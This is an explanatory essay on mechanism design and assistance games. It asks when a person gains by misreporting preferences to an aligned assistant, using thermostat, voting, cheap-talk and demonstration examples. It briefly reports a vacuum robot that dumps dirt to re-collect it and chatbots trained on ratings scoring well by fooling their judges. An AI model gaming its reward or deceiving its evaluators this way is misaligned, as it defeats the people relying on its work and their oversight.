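# Why a person has no reason to lie to an assistant that optimises their true preferences, and when they do

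## A person with private preferences and an assistant that must learn them

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies rules for turning people's reports of what they want into decisions. Auctions and votes are the standard cases. Only the people know what they want, and many rules give them a reason to misreport it. In an auction where the winner pays their own bid, a bidder does better by offering less than the item is worth to them. If the winner pays the second-highest bid instead, a low bid gains nothing. Economists call such a rule incentive compatible, meaning that nobody does better by misreporting.

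The bidder in the first auction bids low because the seller also wants the money. Over the past decade or so, artificial intelligence researchers have studied an assistant that receives a person's reports but has no such interest of its own. Its objective is that person's utility, and it is unsure only about what the person likes. With an *aligned* assistant like this, the conflict that drives misreporting in auctions is gone, so the person seems to have no reason to lie. The argument is good, but it depends on premises that are easy to miss, which the example of an office thermostat illustrates.

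### What the thermostat has to learn

Someone works alone in a small office where a thermostat controls the heating and must learn that the person is most comfortable at 24 °C. This unknown number is the preference parameter, θ, which determines how much the person likes each outcome. A single number is roughly enough for heating. For an assistant that books trips, θ would be a list that includes how much money an hour saved is worth and how much the person minds a night flight. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that writes software, for which θ could be the set of tests the finished program should pass.

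The thermostat has to infer θ from reports, meaning anything the person says or does that bears on θ. Awalgaonkar, Bilionis and colleagues (2019) built almost exactly this system in *Learning Personalized Thermal Preferences via Bayesian Active Learning with Unimodality Constraints*. They assumed that each office worker has a hidden utility function over temperatures, with a single peak somewhere between 20 and 28 °C. They held the room at one temperature for half an hour and then asked how the worker felt. The worker could answer "prefer warmer", "prefer cooler" or "satisfied", and the researchers took "prefer warmer" to mean that utility was still rising at that temperature, so the peak was higher. After pilot studies, they decided against asking people to compare two temperatures, because the room took about half an hour to change and people were likely to have forgotten the first temperature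 by then. The system used the answers to pick the next temperature, and it needed between 5 and 11 answers to find the worker's favourite.

Such an assistant needs two sets of assumptions before it receives an answer. Its *prior* is its initial belief about θ, meaning a list of probabilities that it acts on. Its *signal model* is what it assumes about which reports people with each θ would make.

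Suppose the thermostat considers only two kinds of people, those who like 21 °C and those who like 24 °C. Its prior is 70 per cent for the first kind and 30 per cent for the second. The room is at 22 °C. Under the signal model, a person who likes 24 °C would ask for more heat at this temperature nine times in ten. A person who likes 21 °C would do so one time in ten, perhaps because they have just come in from the cold or pressed the wrong button. The person answers "prefer warmer".

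Bayes' rule tells the thermostat what to do with the answer. Multiply the prior probability of each kind of person by the probability that this kind of person would have given this answer, then rescale the results so that they add up to one:

P(likes 24 | "warmer") = (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.27 / 0.34 ≈ 0.79

The person's one-word answer raises the probability that they like 24 °C from 30 to 79 per cent. This new probability is the *posterior*, and it is the prior for the next answer.

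The thermostat then sets the temperature. If discomfort grows with the square of the distance from the person's favourite temperature, the best setting under uncertainty is the probability-weighted average of the possible favourites. That average was 21.9 °C before the answer and is now about 23.4 °C. A second "warmer", given the same weight as the first, would raise the probability to 97 per cent and the setting to 23.9 °C.

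The figure of 79 per cent comes entirely from the prior and from the 0.9 and 0.1 in the signal model. The word "warmer" has no force apart from them. So a great deal hangs on where a signal model comes from, and Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give the recipe that much of the field uses. Treat whatever the person did as a choice from a set of options, work out what each option would have meant for the assistant's behaviour, and assume that people tend to choose the options that are better for them:

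P(choice | θ) ∝ exp(β × reward of that choice under θ)

The number β measures how reliably people choose well. At β = 0 they choose at random, so their choices carry no information about θ. As β grows, the probability that they choose the best option approaches 1. The same inference applies to many kinds of behaviour. When someone switches a robot off, they could have left it running, so the robot can infer that whatever it was about to do was worse than stopping. On this view, doing nothing is also a choice, and it too gives evidence about θ.

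### The assistance game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turned this situation into a game, often called CIRL or an *assistance game*, in which a person and an assistant act in a shared world. The formal description lists the possible states of the world, the actions open to each player, a rule for how the actions change the state, the possible values of θ, a reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), a prior over starting states and values of θ, and a discount factor for later rewards. In the reward function, s is the state, a_H is the person's action and a_R is the assistant's.

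Two features of the game matter most: both players receive the same reward, which is the person's, and only the person sees θ, though both know the prior.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a repeated version of the game. In each round, the person observes θ and acts. The assistant sees the action but not θ, and responds. Both then receive the same reward, which depends on the two actions and on θ. In the office example, the person turns the dial, the thermostat sets the heating, and the person's comfort is the reward for both.

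An assistant can share a person's reward without sharing their tastes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that watches someone in the morning and learns that the person wants coffee. The robot does not need to want coffee itself. Its goal is always for things to go well by the person's own standards, and as it learns, it revises its estimate of what that involves.

By contrast, a thermostat with a fixed goal, such as "keep the sensor at 21 °C", has nothing to learn about the person. A shiver or a complaint doesn't affect its setting, because it doesn't use beliefs about the person to choose one. If 21 °C is the wrong temperature, the thermostat will maintain it anyway. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite a textbook example of a vacuum robot that earns reward for each bit of dirt it cleans up. Its best policy is to dump the dirt and clean it up again. Goals that people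 write down are often wrong in this way, and the assistance game addresses the problem by treating what the person says as evidence about the goal.

Developers train many chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the answers and training favours the kinds they judge well. Laidlaw and colleagues object that a system can score well on that measure by fooling the judges, whereas in an assistance game its score depends on the true reward. This difference also changes the effect of a false answer from the person. Suppose someone is cold but taps "satisfied" on a thermostat to be polite. The tap raises the score of a thermostat trained on ratings, but in an assistance game it misleads the thermostat about the person's preferences, and the cold room that follows lowers the score for both of them.

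That is also why the person has a reason to teach. Their comfort depends on the setting, and the setting depends on the thermostat's belief. In the small calculation, a person who likes 24 °C and reports nothing is left 2.1 degrees too cold; after one report of "warmer", the gap is 0.6 degrees. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues remark that the shared reward gives the person a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn. The person therefore needs no rule or payment to be informative. This incentive appears only when the person is modelled as a player. An earlier version of the idea, which Fern and colleagues published in 2014, treated the person as part of the environment, and so as having no incentives.

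Because both players know the prior, a person who also knows how the assistant interprets actions can work out what it would believe after each action they might take. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, conclude that the assistant's belief is strategically relevant to the person, who can choose actions to influence it. Mostly this is what people do when they choose their words for a listener. But the person's actions also earn reward directly, and the best action for earning reward may not be the best for conveying information, a complication that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues put at the centre of their work.

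Laidlaw and colleagues used one of these games to train an assistant that helps people build houses in Minecraft, where θ was the finished house and could take more than 10^400 values. When the assistant built the walls too high, the human player broke a single block, and the assistant inferred the right height and removed the other extra blocks. In a study with real players, the assistant significantly reduced the number of actions they needed.

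### Truth, silence, teaching and lying

Back in the office, the person can do four quite different things with what they know.

In a room at 22 °C, a person who prefers 24 °C can truthfully say "warmer" or "24", but "24" is more informative because "warmer" is true for anyone who prefers a temperature above 22 °C. *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) distinguishes a true message, which places the person's preference θ in a set that contains it, from the whole truth, which gives θ exactly.

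The person can stay silent, and the effect depends on the signal model. A thermostat that ignores silence keeps its prior and leaves the room at 21.9 °C. A thermostat that follows Jeon and colleagues treats the lack of a request for heat as evidence. With the same numbers as before, the probability that the person likes 24 °C then falls from 30 to about 5 per cent, and the room cools to 21.1 °C. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) sets out the traditional philosophical account, on which lying requires a statement, so silence is not a lie unless the parties have agreed beforehand that it will stand for one. Silence can still deceive. Sobel calls a message deceptive, roughly, when it leaves the listener further from the truth than some other available message would have, and this person could have said "warmer".

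The person can send a teaching signal, a report they choose because the assistant will learn the right thing from it, even if it is not the plainest or most rewarding thing to do. According to Google's *How Nest thermostats learn*, older Nest learning thermostats become less sensitive after about a week and then respond only to a pattern of at least two similar changes. Similar changes on two weekdays in a row alter the schedule for every weekday. Suppose the person now starts work at half past six. On Monday they come in and turn the dial up. On Tuesday they have to leave immediately for a meeting across town, but they turn it up anyway. Tuesday's heat is wasted on an empty room, but the thermostat has the right schedule for Wednesday. Google's *How manually changing the Nest thermostat schedule affects Auto-Schedule* itself suggests turning the ring a few times until the thermostat learns.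 Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of teaching a robot to make coffee. Making a cup efficiently is a poor way to show the robot how, and a good teacher would stop to point out where the spare supplies are.

Or they can lie. A person who likes 21 °C says "warmer" at 22, meaning the thermostat to conclude that they like 24.

The sources define "lie" differently. For Sobel, a lie is any message whose accepted meaning the speaker believes to be false, whatever the speaker hopes to achieve by it. An inflated letter of recommendation is then a lie even if every reader discounts it correctly. The traditional definition adds that the speaker must want the listener to believe the false statement. It also requires the listener to be a person, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists robots, along with goldfish and dogs, among the things one cannot lie to. We can drop the requirement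 that the listener be a person, because even a thermostat that assigns probabilities and acts on them has beliefs in the sense needed here.

The person's intention matters more, because it separates lies from other false reports that look the same from outside. A report is a *misreport* if, taken at face value, it states a θ that the person does not have. It is a *lie* only if the person means the assistant to end up believing something false. Suppose someone likes 24 °C, knows that the thermostat lowers every request, and therefore asks for 26. They have misreported but not lied, because they want the thermostat to arrive at 24, their true preference. Philosophers discuss a close human parallel, in which a speaker tells a distrustful listener something untrue so that the listener will come to believe something true. On the traditional definition, that speaker does not lie either.

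Giving the assistant a false belief helps a person only if it leads to a setting they like better than the one a true belief would have produced. But an assistant that serves their comfort would already choose the setting they like best if it knew θ. When the thermostat believes the lie about 21 °C, the room ends up at 23.4 °C, more than two degrees too warm. Someone who still misstates θ to such an assistant presumably doubts that it will take their answers as they mean them, that its prior leaves enough room for people like them, or that it is working for them at all.

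## Why one person gains nothing by misreporting to an aligned assistant

The claim that a lie cannot help takes one line of algebra. Write u(a, θ) for how much a person with preference parameter θ likes action a, which may be a single setting or a plan for the whole year. Write f(θ) for the action that maximises u(a, θ). An aligned assistant that knew θ would choose f(θ), because it maximises the same u. Now suppose the person reports some other value, θ′, and the assistant believes it. The assistant does f(θ′), and the person, whose tastes have not changed, gets u(f(θ′), θ). But

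u(f(θ′), θ) ≤ u(f(θ), θ)

by the definition of f. For someone with θ, f(θ) is the best action there is, and f(θ′) is just some action.

The office worker likes 24 °C, and their discomfort is again the squared distance from that temperature, so u(a, θ) = −(a − θ)². If they report 24, they get 24 and a utility of 0. Reporting 26 gives them a utility of −4, and reporting 21 gives them −9.

Lying to a thermostat is obviously foolish, but lying to the assistant that books trips is a less obvious mistake. Suppose a person values an hour of their time at €10 and would pay €70 to avoid a night flight. They tell the assistant that an hour is worth €30 to them, because they suspect that people in a hurry get better service.

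| Option | Price | Hours | Full cost at the true €10 an hour | Full cost at the claimed €30 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train | €80 | 9 | €170 | €350 |
| Night flight | €100 | 3 | €200 | €260 |
| Day flight | €180 | 3 | €210 | €270 |

The person exaggerates how urgent the trip is, so the assistant books the night flight. That would be right if the trip were as urgent as they claimed, but it leaves them €30 worse off than the train would have. Exaggerating might get results from an airline's complaints desk, which has to weigh this customer against others. The assistant is serving only this person, so exaggerating just makes it act on preferences they don't have.

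The argument also holds if the assistant only half believes the lie, or if the person says nothing, because f(θ) is at least as good as every other action. No belief the person could give the assistant serves them better than an accurate one. For a lone person reporting to this assistant, telling the truth is what game theory calls a *dominant strategy*, one that does at least as well as any alternative, whatever the other players do.

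Because the inequality is weak, the proof shows that a misreport gains nothing, but not that it always does harm. For example, a thermostat that moves in whole degrees would choose 24 °C both for a person who likes 23.8 °C and for a person who likes 24.1 °C, so either could report the other's preference and get the same temperature.

The proof does not require the assistant's utility to be identical to the person's. *Lecture 4*, from Wolitzky's (2024) graduate course at MIT, gives the condition under which an informed sender can reveal everything to a receiver who then acts: the sender must like the receiver's response to the truth at least as much as the response to any other claim. This is the inequality above, and it holds for identical utilities and for utilities that rank the actions in the same order for each θ. For example, a thermostat that minimised the distance from the person's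 favourite temperature, instead of the squared distance, would still choose 24 °C once it knew θ. The two thermostats would differ only while θ was uncertain. Under the earlier prior, in which 21 °C was more likely than 24 °C, the plain-distance thermostat would choose 21 °C and the squared-distance one 21.9 °C.

### The revelation principle

The proof just given is easily confused with the *revelation principle*, a famous general result in economics about truthful rules. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), which accompanied that year's economics prize, traces the principle's history. Leonid Hurwicz defined a mechanism in 1960 as a system in which people send messages and a fixed rule turns the messages into an outcome. Allan Gibbard formulated the first version of the principle in 1973. Several economists extended it independently later in the decade,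 and Roger Myerson, who shared the 2007 prize with Hurwicz and Eric Maskin, gave it its most general form.

An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing their own strategy while the others keep theirs. By the revelation principle, for any equilibrium of any mechanism, there is a *direct* mechanism, one that just asks people for their private information, in which telling the truth is an equilibrium and leads to the same outcome.

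To prove this, suppose that in the old mechanism a person whose private information is t sends the message m(t). In a new mechanism, people report their information instead, and reporting t′ has the same effect as sending m(t′) had in the old one. A person with t who reported t′ would get the same result as if they had sent m(t′) in the old mechanism. They could have sent that message but preferred to send m(t), so they prefer to report t in the new mechanism.

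The earlier thermostat lowers every request, say by two degrees, so a person who likes 24 °C asks for 26. A keypad could add two degrees to whatever the person types and send the total to the thermostat. When the person types 24, the thermostat receives 26 and sets the room to 24. The person can now report the temperature they want, because the keypad makes the adjustment they used to make themselves.

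The principle lets a designer search only among mechanisms that ask direct questions and reward honest answers, which helps a lot because the set of all possible mechanisms is huge. But it only shows that such a mechanism could be built. Most rules in use are still like the thermostat without the keypad, which gives a person who truthfully enters 24 a room at 22. The fact that a truthful rule could produce the same outcome doesn't give a person a reason to be truthful under the rule they actually face. To know whether they have a reason, we have to check that rule itself. The one-person proof does this for the rule "do f of whatever the person reports" by showing that the truth is a best reply to it.

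A truthful rule doesn't have to serve the interests of the people who report to it. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gives the example of a seller who believes that each bidder's value for an object is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Whatever the number of bidders, the seller earns most by refusing to sell below 50. With a single bidder, this means setting a fixed price of 50. A bidder who values the object at 40 has no reason to lie, because claiming 60 would oblige them to pay 50 for it. They therefore report 40 and don't get the object, even if it is worthless to the seller.

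The seller in that example must also be bound by the rule. After hearing an honest "60", they would want to ignore the price tag and charge 59, and a bidder who expected this would not say "60". Mechanism design usually assumes that the designer can commit to a rule in advance. In the games Wolitzky describes, the receiver can't commit and does whatever seems best after hearing the message. An aligned assistant would follow the rule even without commitment, because once it knows θ, f(θ) is the best choice by its own objective. The person therefore has no reason to fear that it will depart from the rule after hearing the truth.

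### Gibbard's theorem and the one person it exempts

When a rule has to serve several people, often no acceptable version makes truthful reporting everyone's best choice. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, confirmed earlier theorists' suspicion that no significant voting system without an element of chance can rule out strategic voting. If such a system has at least three possible outcomes, then either one voter is a dictator or some voter can sometimes do better by misrepresenting their preferences. Mark Satterthwaite published a matching result in 1975.

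Suppose seven office workers vote on the heating. The setting with the most votes wins, and ties go to the lower one. Three want 20 °C, three want 22 and one wants 24. If everyone votes honestly, 20 wins the tie. The worker who wants 24 prefers 22 to 20, so they vote for 22 and it wins. Gibbard's theorem means that changing the rule can't remove such opportunities for every possible set of preferences, unless the new rule leaves only two settings to choose from or lets one person decide.

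Gibbard's proof uses Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem on combining several people's rankings into one, as Vlek (2009) explains in *Allan Gibbard*. Gibbard takes a voting rule that gives everybody a dominant strategy, uses it to construct a collective ranking, and shows that this ranking satisfies all of Arrow's conditions except the one that forbids a dictator. By Arrow's theorem, there must then be a dictator over the ranking, and that person also dictates the result of the vote. Adding chance only slightly widens the options. Gibbard (1978), in *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes*, showed that a rule that uses chance and still gives everybody a dominant strategy is a lottery over simpler rules, in each of which either a single player controls the outcome or only two outcomes are possible.

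A "dictator" here is a player who has, for every possible outcome, a strategy that secures it whatever the others do. A person alone in an office with a working thermostat is a dictator in this sense, because they can get any temperature on the dial by asking for it. The theorem excludes manipulation-proof rules only where there is no dictator, so it doesn't rule out a manipulation-proof assistant with one principal.

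The exemption alone doesn't make honesty the best policy. The person facing the thermostat that lowers every request is a dictator too, since they can get any temperature by asking for two degrees more. Their dominant strategy is to ask for 26 when they want 24, which isn't the literal truth. Gibbard's *game form* specifies which outcome follows from which moves, but not which move is honest. Vlek points out in her slides that talk of manipulation only makes sense once somebody has specified, for each set of preferences, the move that honestly represents it. A sole principal therefore always has a best move, but it counts as telling the truth only if the assistant attaches the right meaning to it.

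### Two people and one thermostat

A second person now shares the office. The first likes 20 °C and the second likes 24 °C. The thermostat minimises the sum of their discomforts, each measured as the squared distance from that person's favourite temperature, so it chooses the average of the two favourites. If both are honest, it sets the room to 22 °C, two degrees from each person's favourite.

Now let the first person report 16:

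(16 + 24) / 2 = 20

They get exactly the temperature they want, but their colleague is four degrees too cold, and total discomfort doubles from 4 + 4 = 8 to 0 + 16 = 16. The thermostat worked correctly, since 20 is the best setting for the reported preferences of 16 and 24. If the first person had told the same lie while alone, the thermostat would have set the room to 16, four degrees colder than they like.

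Lying helps this person because the thermostat's objective is only partly theirs. Their colleague can exaggerate too, reporting 28 to bring the room back to 22, and the first person can answer with 12. The exaggeration stops at the ends of the dial. By then, the dial's range affects the temperature more than either person does. If the dial runs from 10 to 30 °C, they end up reporting 10 and 30, and the room is at 20. If it runs from 16 to 32, the room is at 24.

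*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) applies this to assistance games in which one robot serves several people. The robot watches each person carry out a task, infers what they all want, and then acts to maximise the total. The game is fully cooperative with one person but not with several. When several people care little about the task they perform for the robot's benefit, Gibbard's theorem applies, so only two-outcome rules and dictatorships give everyone a dominant strategy. The paper also computes one person's best demonstration against two different partners in a small simulated grid. Honest behaviour was best when the partner's tastes overlapped with that person's own, but not when they clashed. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games: Definition and Collegial Mechanisms* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) gives a formula for the ideal false demonstration,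 which is N times what you want minus the sum of what the others show, where N is the number of people. For the two office workers that is 2 × 20 − 24 = 16. The paper also describes a remedy, which is to make people live with the results of their own demonstrations. Honesty is best again if a false demonstration leaves them sufficiently worse off. In a vote among three people on three options, the share of possible preferences open to manipulation fell from a third to a ninth once people's own choices counted as much for them as the robot's.

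Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) showed in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the same conflict arises when developers train chatbots on human judgements. In one of their examples, two people judge two answers. One judge cares only about the first of two qualities, and the other cares only about the second. Answer A has half a unit of each quality, while answer B has three quarters of a unit of the first and none of the second. Honest judgements give A a total of 1 and B 0.75, so the system learns to produce A. The first judge prefers B, and can get it by pretending to dislike the second quality as strongly as the other judge likes it. They also proved that, for one existing training method, a single strategic judge can in the worst case make the result almost arbitrarily bad.

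They also showed that if a method never rewards misreporting by any of k judges, then in the worst case it achieves at most 1/k of the welfare that the best policy would. With one judge the limit is 1, so ensuring honesty needn't reduce welfare, which agrees with the one-person proof.

In some special cases, people have little or no reason to misreport. If everyone has a single favourite temperature and likes others less the further away they are, the thermostat can use the median report. With favourites of 20, 23 and 24, the median is 23, and the person who likes 20 can report 16 or 5 without changing it. Gibbard's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that people might rank the options in any order. Kleine Buening and colleagues also base their remedy on a median. Under extra assumptions, it leaves judges with little to gain from misreporting, and it approaches the best policy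 as the numbers of judges and judgements grow.

Whether someone who uses a chatbot alone has a reason to misreport depends on where the report goes. An instruction in a conversation goes to an assistant with one principal. But a thumbs-down that a developer uses to train the next model is more like a vote, and the person who gives it may have the same reason to exaggerate as the office worker who reports 16.

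### What if the assistant ignores the report?

The one-person proof assumes that the assistant treats the reported θ′ as true. In a game, however, the assistant's interpretation of messages is part of its strategy, so it needs a reason to believe them. The person's reports are usually *cheap talk*, which means they don't directly affect payoffs, bind nobody and can't be checked. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, complain that economists sometimes suppose that such talk generally leads to efficient outcomes and at other times that nobody should ever believe it. They think both views are wrong.

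When two players' interests coincide, there is an equilibrium in which the sender reveals everything. But Wolitzky points out that every cheap-talk game, including those of pure common interest, also has a *babbling equilibrium*, in which messages carry no information.

The office example has such an equilibrium. The prior is still 70 per cent for 21 °C and 30 per cent for 24. The panel has two buttons, marked "21" and "24", and the person presses one at random. Since the press carries no information about their preference, the thermostat's best response is to ignore it and stay at 21.9. Since the thermostat ignores the panel, the person gains nothing by lying, as the proof showed, but also gains nothing by telling the truth. Neither can do better by changing alone. The average discomfort is 0.7 × 0.9² + 0.3 × 2.1² = 1.89, whereas honest presses and a thermostat that acted on them would bring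 it to zero.

There is also more than one informative equilibrium. Suppose both sides take "21" to mean 24 and "24" to mean 21. A person who likes 24 presses "21", and the thermostat heats the room to 24. This code works as well as the literal one. With nine buttons for the whole temperatures from 20 to 28 °C, there are 9! = 362,880 ways to match buttons to temperatures, and each would work perfectly if both sides followed it. In all but one of them, some people press a button labelled with a temperature they don't want. These are misreports but not lies, since nobody means to deceive.

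If the person uses the literal code but the thermostat uses the swapped one, a person who likes 24 gets 21 and a person who likes 21 gets 24. The discomfort is 9 in both cases, far worse than if the thermostat had set the temperature without using the panel.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged this gap in the original assistance game. The optimal pair of strategies they compute is the best that the person and robot can do if they coordinate perfectly before the person learns θ. They noted that nobody can program the person's strategy, and left it to future work to explain how two independent actors would arrive at such a pair. Economists had met the same difficulty with the revelation principle, which guarantees that truthful reporting is an equilibrium but not that it is the only one. Maskin asked when a mechanism can be designed so that all its equilibria are good.

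Several studies suggest that babbling is fragile when people have common interests. Andreas Blume, Yong-Gwan Kim and Joel Sobel studied in 1993 which outcomes survive when strategies evolve. According to the abstract in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, the stable outcomes in common-interest games are efficient. This counts against babbling but not against the swapped code, which is as efficient as the literal one. Stefano Demichelis and Jörgen Weibull argued in 2008 that a preference for honesty helps to select the efficient outcome in coordination games, even if it only breaks ties. Heller (2013), in *Language, Meaning, and Games*, replied that the result depends on how abruptly this tie-breaker enters people's preferences, and not on a slight aversion to lying as such.

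Even a little honesty disturbs babbling. Suppose one person in ten presses the literally true button without thinking about strategy, while the rest press at random. Then 55 per cent of those who like 24 press "24", as do 45 per cent of those who like 21. By Bayes' rule, a press of "24" raises the probability that the person likes 24 from 30 to about 34 per cent, so the best setting moves from 21.9 to 22.0. This small change is enough to give everyone who likes 24 a reason to press "24", and the more of them do, the more the thermostat should rely on the button. Ignoring the panel would remain sensible only if the strategic people exactly cancelled out the honest ones. The swapped code is harder to disturb. If nine people in ten use it, the thermostat should interpret the buttons as the majority does, which will leave the honest tenth uncomfortable.

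In practice, people and machines presumably avoid the swapped code because the numbers on the buttons already have meanings. Blume (2022), in *Meaning in Communication Games*, models this by starting from a language that exists before the game and working out step by step how a sender would reason about using it. The method makes sharp predictions in games of common interest. A developer can go further and build the assistant to take words in their ordinary sense. The assistant's reading of a report is then fixed before the person says anything, so the one-person proof applies as it stands.

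### What the proof assumes

For a single person, then, reporting the truth is a best choice if the following premises hold.

- The assistant's objective is the person's own utility. The proof uses the same u to choose the action and to judge it. If the thermostat also cares about the heating bill, the setting it picks on learning θ may be too cold, and an exaggerated report might correct it.
- The person knows θ and cares only about what the assistant does. Someone who is embarrassed to ask for more heat, or would rather keep the reason private, has a stake in the report itself, and u(a, θ) leaves that out.
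- A full report is possible and costs nothing. A person who can state θ exactly has no use for anything cleverer. With only a few buttons, or a θ too long to write down, they have to choose which part of the truth to convey and may do better with a teaching signal.
- The assistant reads the report as the person means it. To a thermostat that lowers every request by two degrees, "24" is the wrong thing to say.
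- Person and assistant hold the same beliefs about the world. If the sensor hangs above a radiator and shows 24 °C when the desk is at 22, the thermostat will stop heating too early even though it knows θ perfectly. A person who has noticed this does better by asking for 26.
- The person knows that all of this is so. People choose their reports by what they expect to happen. Someone who wrongly believes that the thermostat lowers every request will ask it for 26 and sit in a room two degrees too warm.

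## When the best signal is not the plain truth

The one-person proof assumed that the person could state θ exactly and without effort, but often they can't. Nobody can write down everything they want from a house, and someone showing a robot how to do a job communicates mostly by doing it. Each action then has to both earn reward and inform the assistant, so even with a perfectly aligned assistant, the person can have a reason to choose an action other than the one they like best.

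### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a person and a robot assistant who make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1, so someone with θ = 0.49 slightly prefers staples. The person first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The assistant watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. At the start, the assistant considers every value of θ equally likely, and the person can communicate with it only through what they make.

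Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that in games like this, where the person demonstrates first and the assistant then works alone without learning anything more, the assistant does best by acting as if θ were equal to the average of its belief. Here, it should make 90 staples if that average is below 4/9, 90 paperclips if it is above 5/9, and 50 of each if it is in between.

Suppose the assistant expects an *expert demonstration*, in which the person makes whatever is worth most to them at that moment. Such a person makes two staples if θ is below 0.5, two paperclips if θ is above 0.5, and one of each only if θ is exactly 0.5. If the assistant sees two staples, it concludes that θ is between 0 and 0.5, acts on the average of 0.25 and makes 90 staples. If it sees one of each, it concludes that θ is exactly 0.5 and makes 50 of each.

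A person with θ = 0.49 values two staples at 2 × 0.51 = 1.02 and one of each at 1, so the greedy choice is two staples. But the 90 staples that follow are worth only 45.9, while 50 of each would be worth 50. If the person makes one of each, they give up 0.02 now and gain 4.1 later.

To see how far from 0.5 this reasoning extends, add up the two rounds. A paperclip and a staple are together worth 1 whatever θ is, so one of each followed by 50 of each is always worth 51. Two staples followed by 90 more are worth 92(1 − θ), and two paperclips followed by 90 more are worth 92θ. One of each is therefore at least as good as either alternative when

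51 ≥ 92(1 − θ), which means θ ≥ 41/92 ≈ 0.446,

and

51 ≥ 92θ, which means θ ≤ 51/92 ≈ 0.554.

| θ | Cost now of making one of each | Gain later | Total from two staples | Total from one of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.20 | −4.00 | 55.20 | 51 |
| 0.445 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 51.06 | 51 |
| 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 50.60 | 51 |
| 0.49 | 0.02 | 4.10 | 46.92 | 51 |

The row for 0.445 shows that informing the assistant can lose a person more than it gains. This person would prefer 50 of each, and an assistant that knew θ would make them. But sending the signal loses 0.11 and gains only 0.05, so the person makes two staples and accepts the 90 that the assistant then makes.

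For the person at 0.49, however, the lack of a common language hardly matters. If they could say "0.49", they would make two staples, still get 50 of each, and end up with 51.02, instead of the 51 they get by making one of each.

The example proves Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' Theorem 3, that in some games an expert demonstration is not the best response to an assistant that expects one. The theorem establishes only that such games exist, and even in this one, about eight people in nine should make what they like best if θ is spread evenly. Still, methods in *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infer people's goals from their behaviour, usually assume that the person is simply doing the task well, and the result undermines that assumption. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that experienced users of such systems will probably choose demonstrations that teach quickly over ones that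 earn the most reward.

The assistant responds the same way even if it learns that people make one of each throughout the interval. It then takes that act to mean that θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, but the average is still 0.5, so it still makes 50 of each. Two staples now mean that θ is below 41/92, and the assistant still responds by making 90 staples. Neither side has a reason to change, and this is the equilibrium that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compute.

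### When teaching costs nothing

The person at 0.49 gives up a little to be understood. In a block-building game that Lazarski and Fernández Fisac analyse, people can make themselves understood without giving anything up, but only if the robot expects them to try.

Two blocks are stacked, and the person and the robot will each add one. The person wants either a wide shape, with both new blocks at the side, or a tall one, with one new block at the side and one on top. To get the wide shape, the person has to place their block at the side, but to get the tall shape they can place it in either position and leave the other to the robot.

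A robot that expects people simply to build will treat a side block as weak evidence for the wide shape, because half of those who want the tall shape would also place one. If its prior probability for the wide shape is b, a side block raises it to 2b/(1 + b). A prior of 20 per cent rises to 33 per cent, so the robot puts the last block on top and completes the wrong shape. If the person started on top instead, the robot would put its block at the side and complete the same wrong shape. Whenever the prior for the wide shape is below a third, nothing this person does can get it built, however competent the robot thinks they are. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this limit an *inference ceiling*.

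Oddly, the remedy is for people who want the tall shape to always start on top, which leaves them no worse off. A side block can then only come from someone who wants the wide shape, so a robot that expects this can be certain after one move. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac compare this convention to a focal point, a solution people settle on without discussion, such as meeting at noon. They prove that when every goal has its own signal and no signal leaves the person worse off, one round of reasoning about each other's behaviour gives the person and the robot an optimal pair of strategies.

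In the block game, the people who want the tall shape choose the more informative of two equally good ways to build it, and nothing anyone does could count as false. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, give a similar example with numbers. Someone teaching the concept of even numbers could offer 2, 2, 2 or 2, 4, 6. Both are correct, but a learner could easily take the first series to mean "the number 2".

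### Demonstrations on a grid

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested instructive demonstrations on a larger problem, in which a simulated person steers a robot around a grid. The robot only observes for the first half of the time. The researchers then put it in a random square and let it act alone. The reward in each square depends on its distance from several fixed points, and θ is a list of weights between −1 and 1, one for each point. The robot infers the weights with a standard method designed for roughly expert behaviour.

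An expert demonstrator heads straight for the most rewarding area and stays there, so the robot learns little beyond where that area is. In the researchers' illustrated example, the grid has two areas of high reward. An instructive demonstrator visits both, which gives the robot a much better idea of the whole grid.

Working out the ideal demonstration would take too long, so the researchers used an approximation. The simulated person chooses the path τ that maximises

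φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

Here φ(τ) in effect records how much time the path spends near each fixed point, and φ_θ is the record the robot would expect from someone with the true θ. The first term is the reward collected along the path. The second is a penalty for a path that would mislead the robot about θ, and η sets the penalty's weight relative to the reward.

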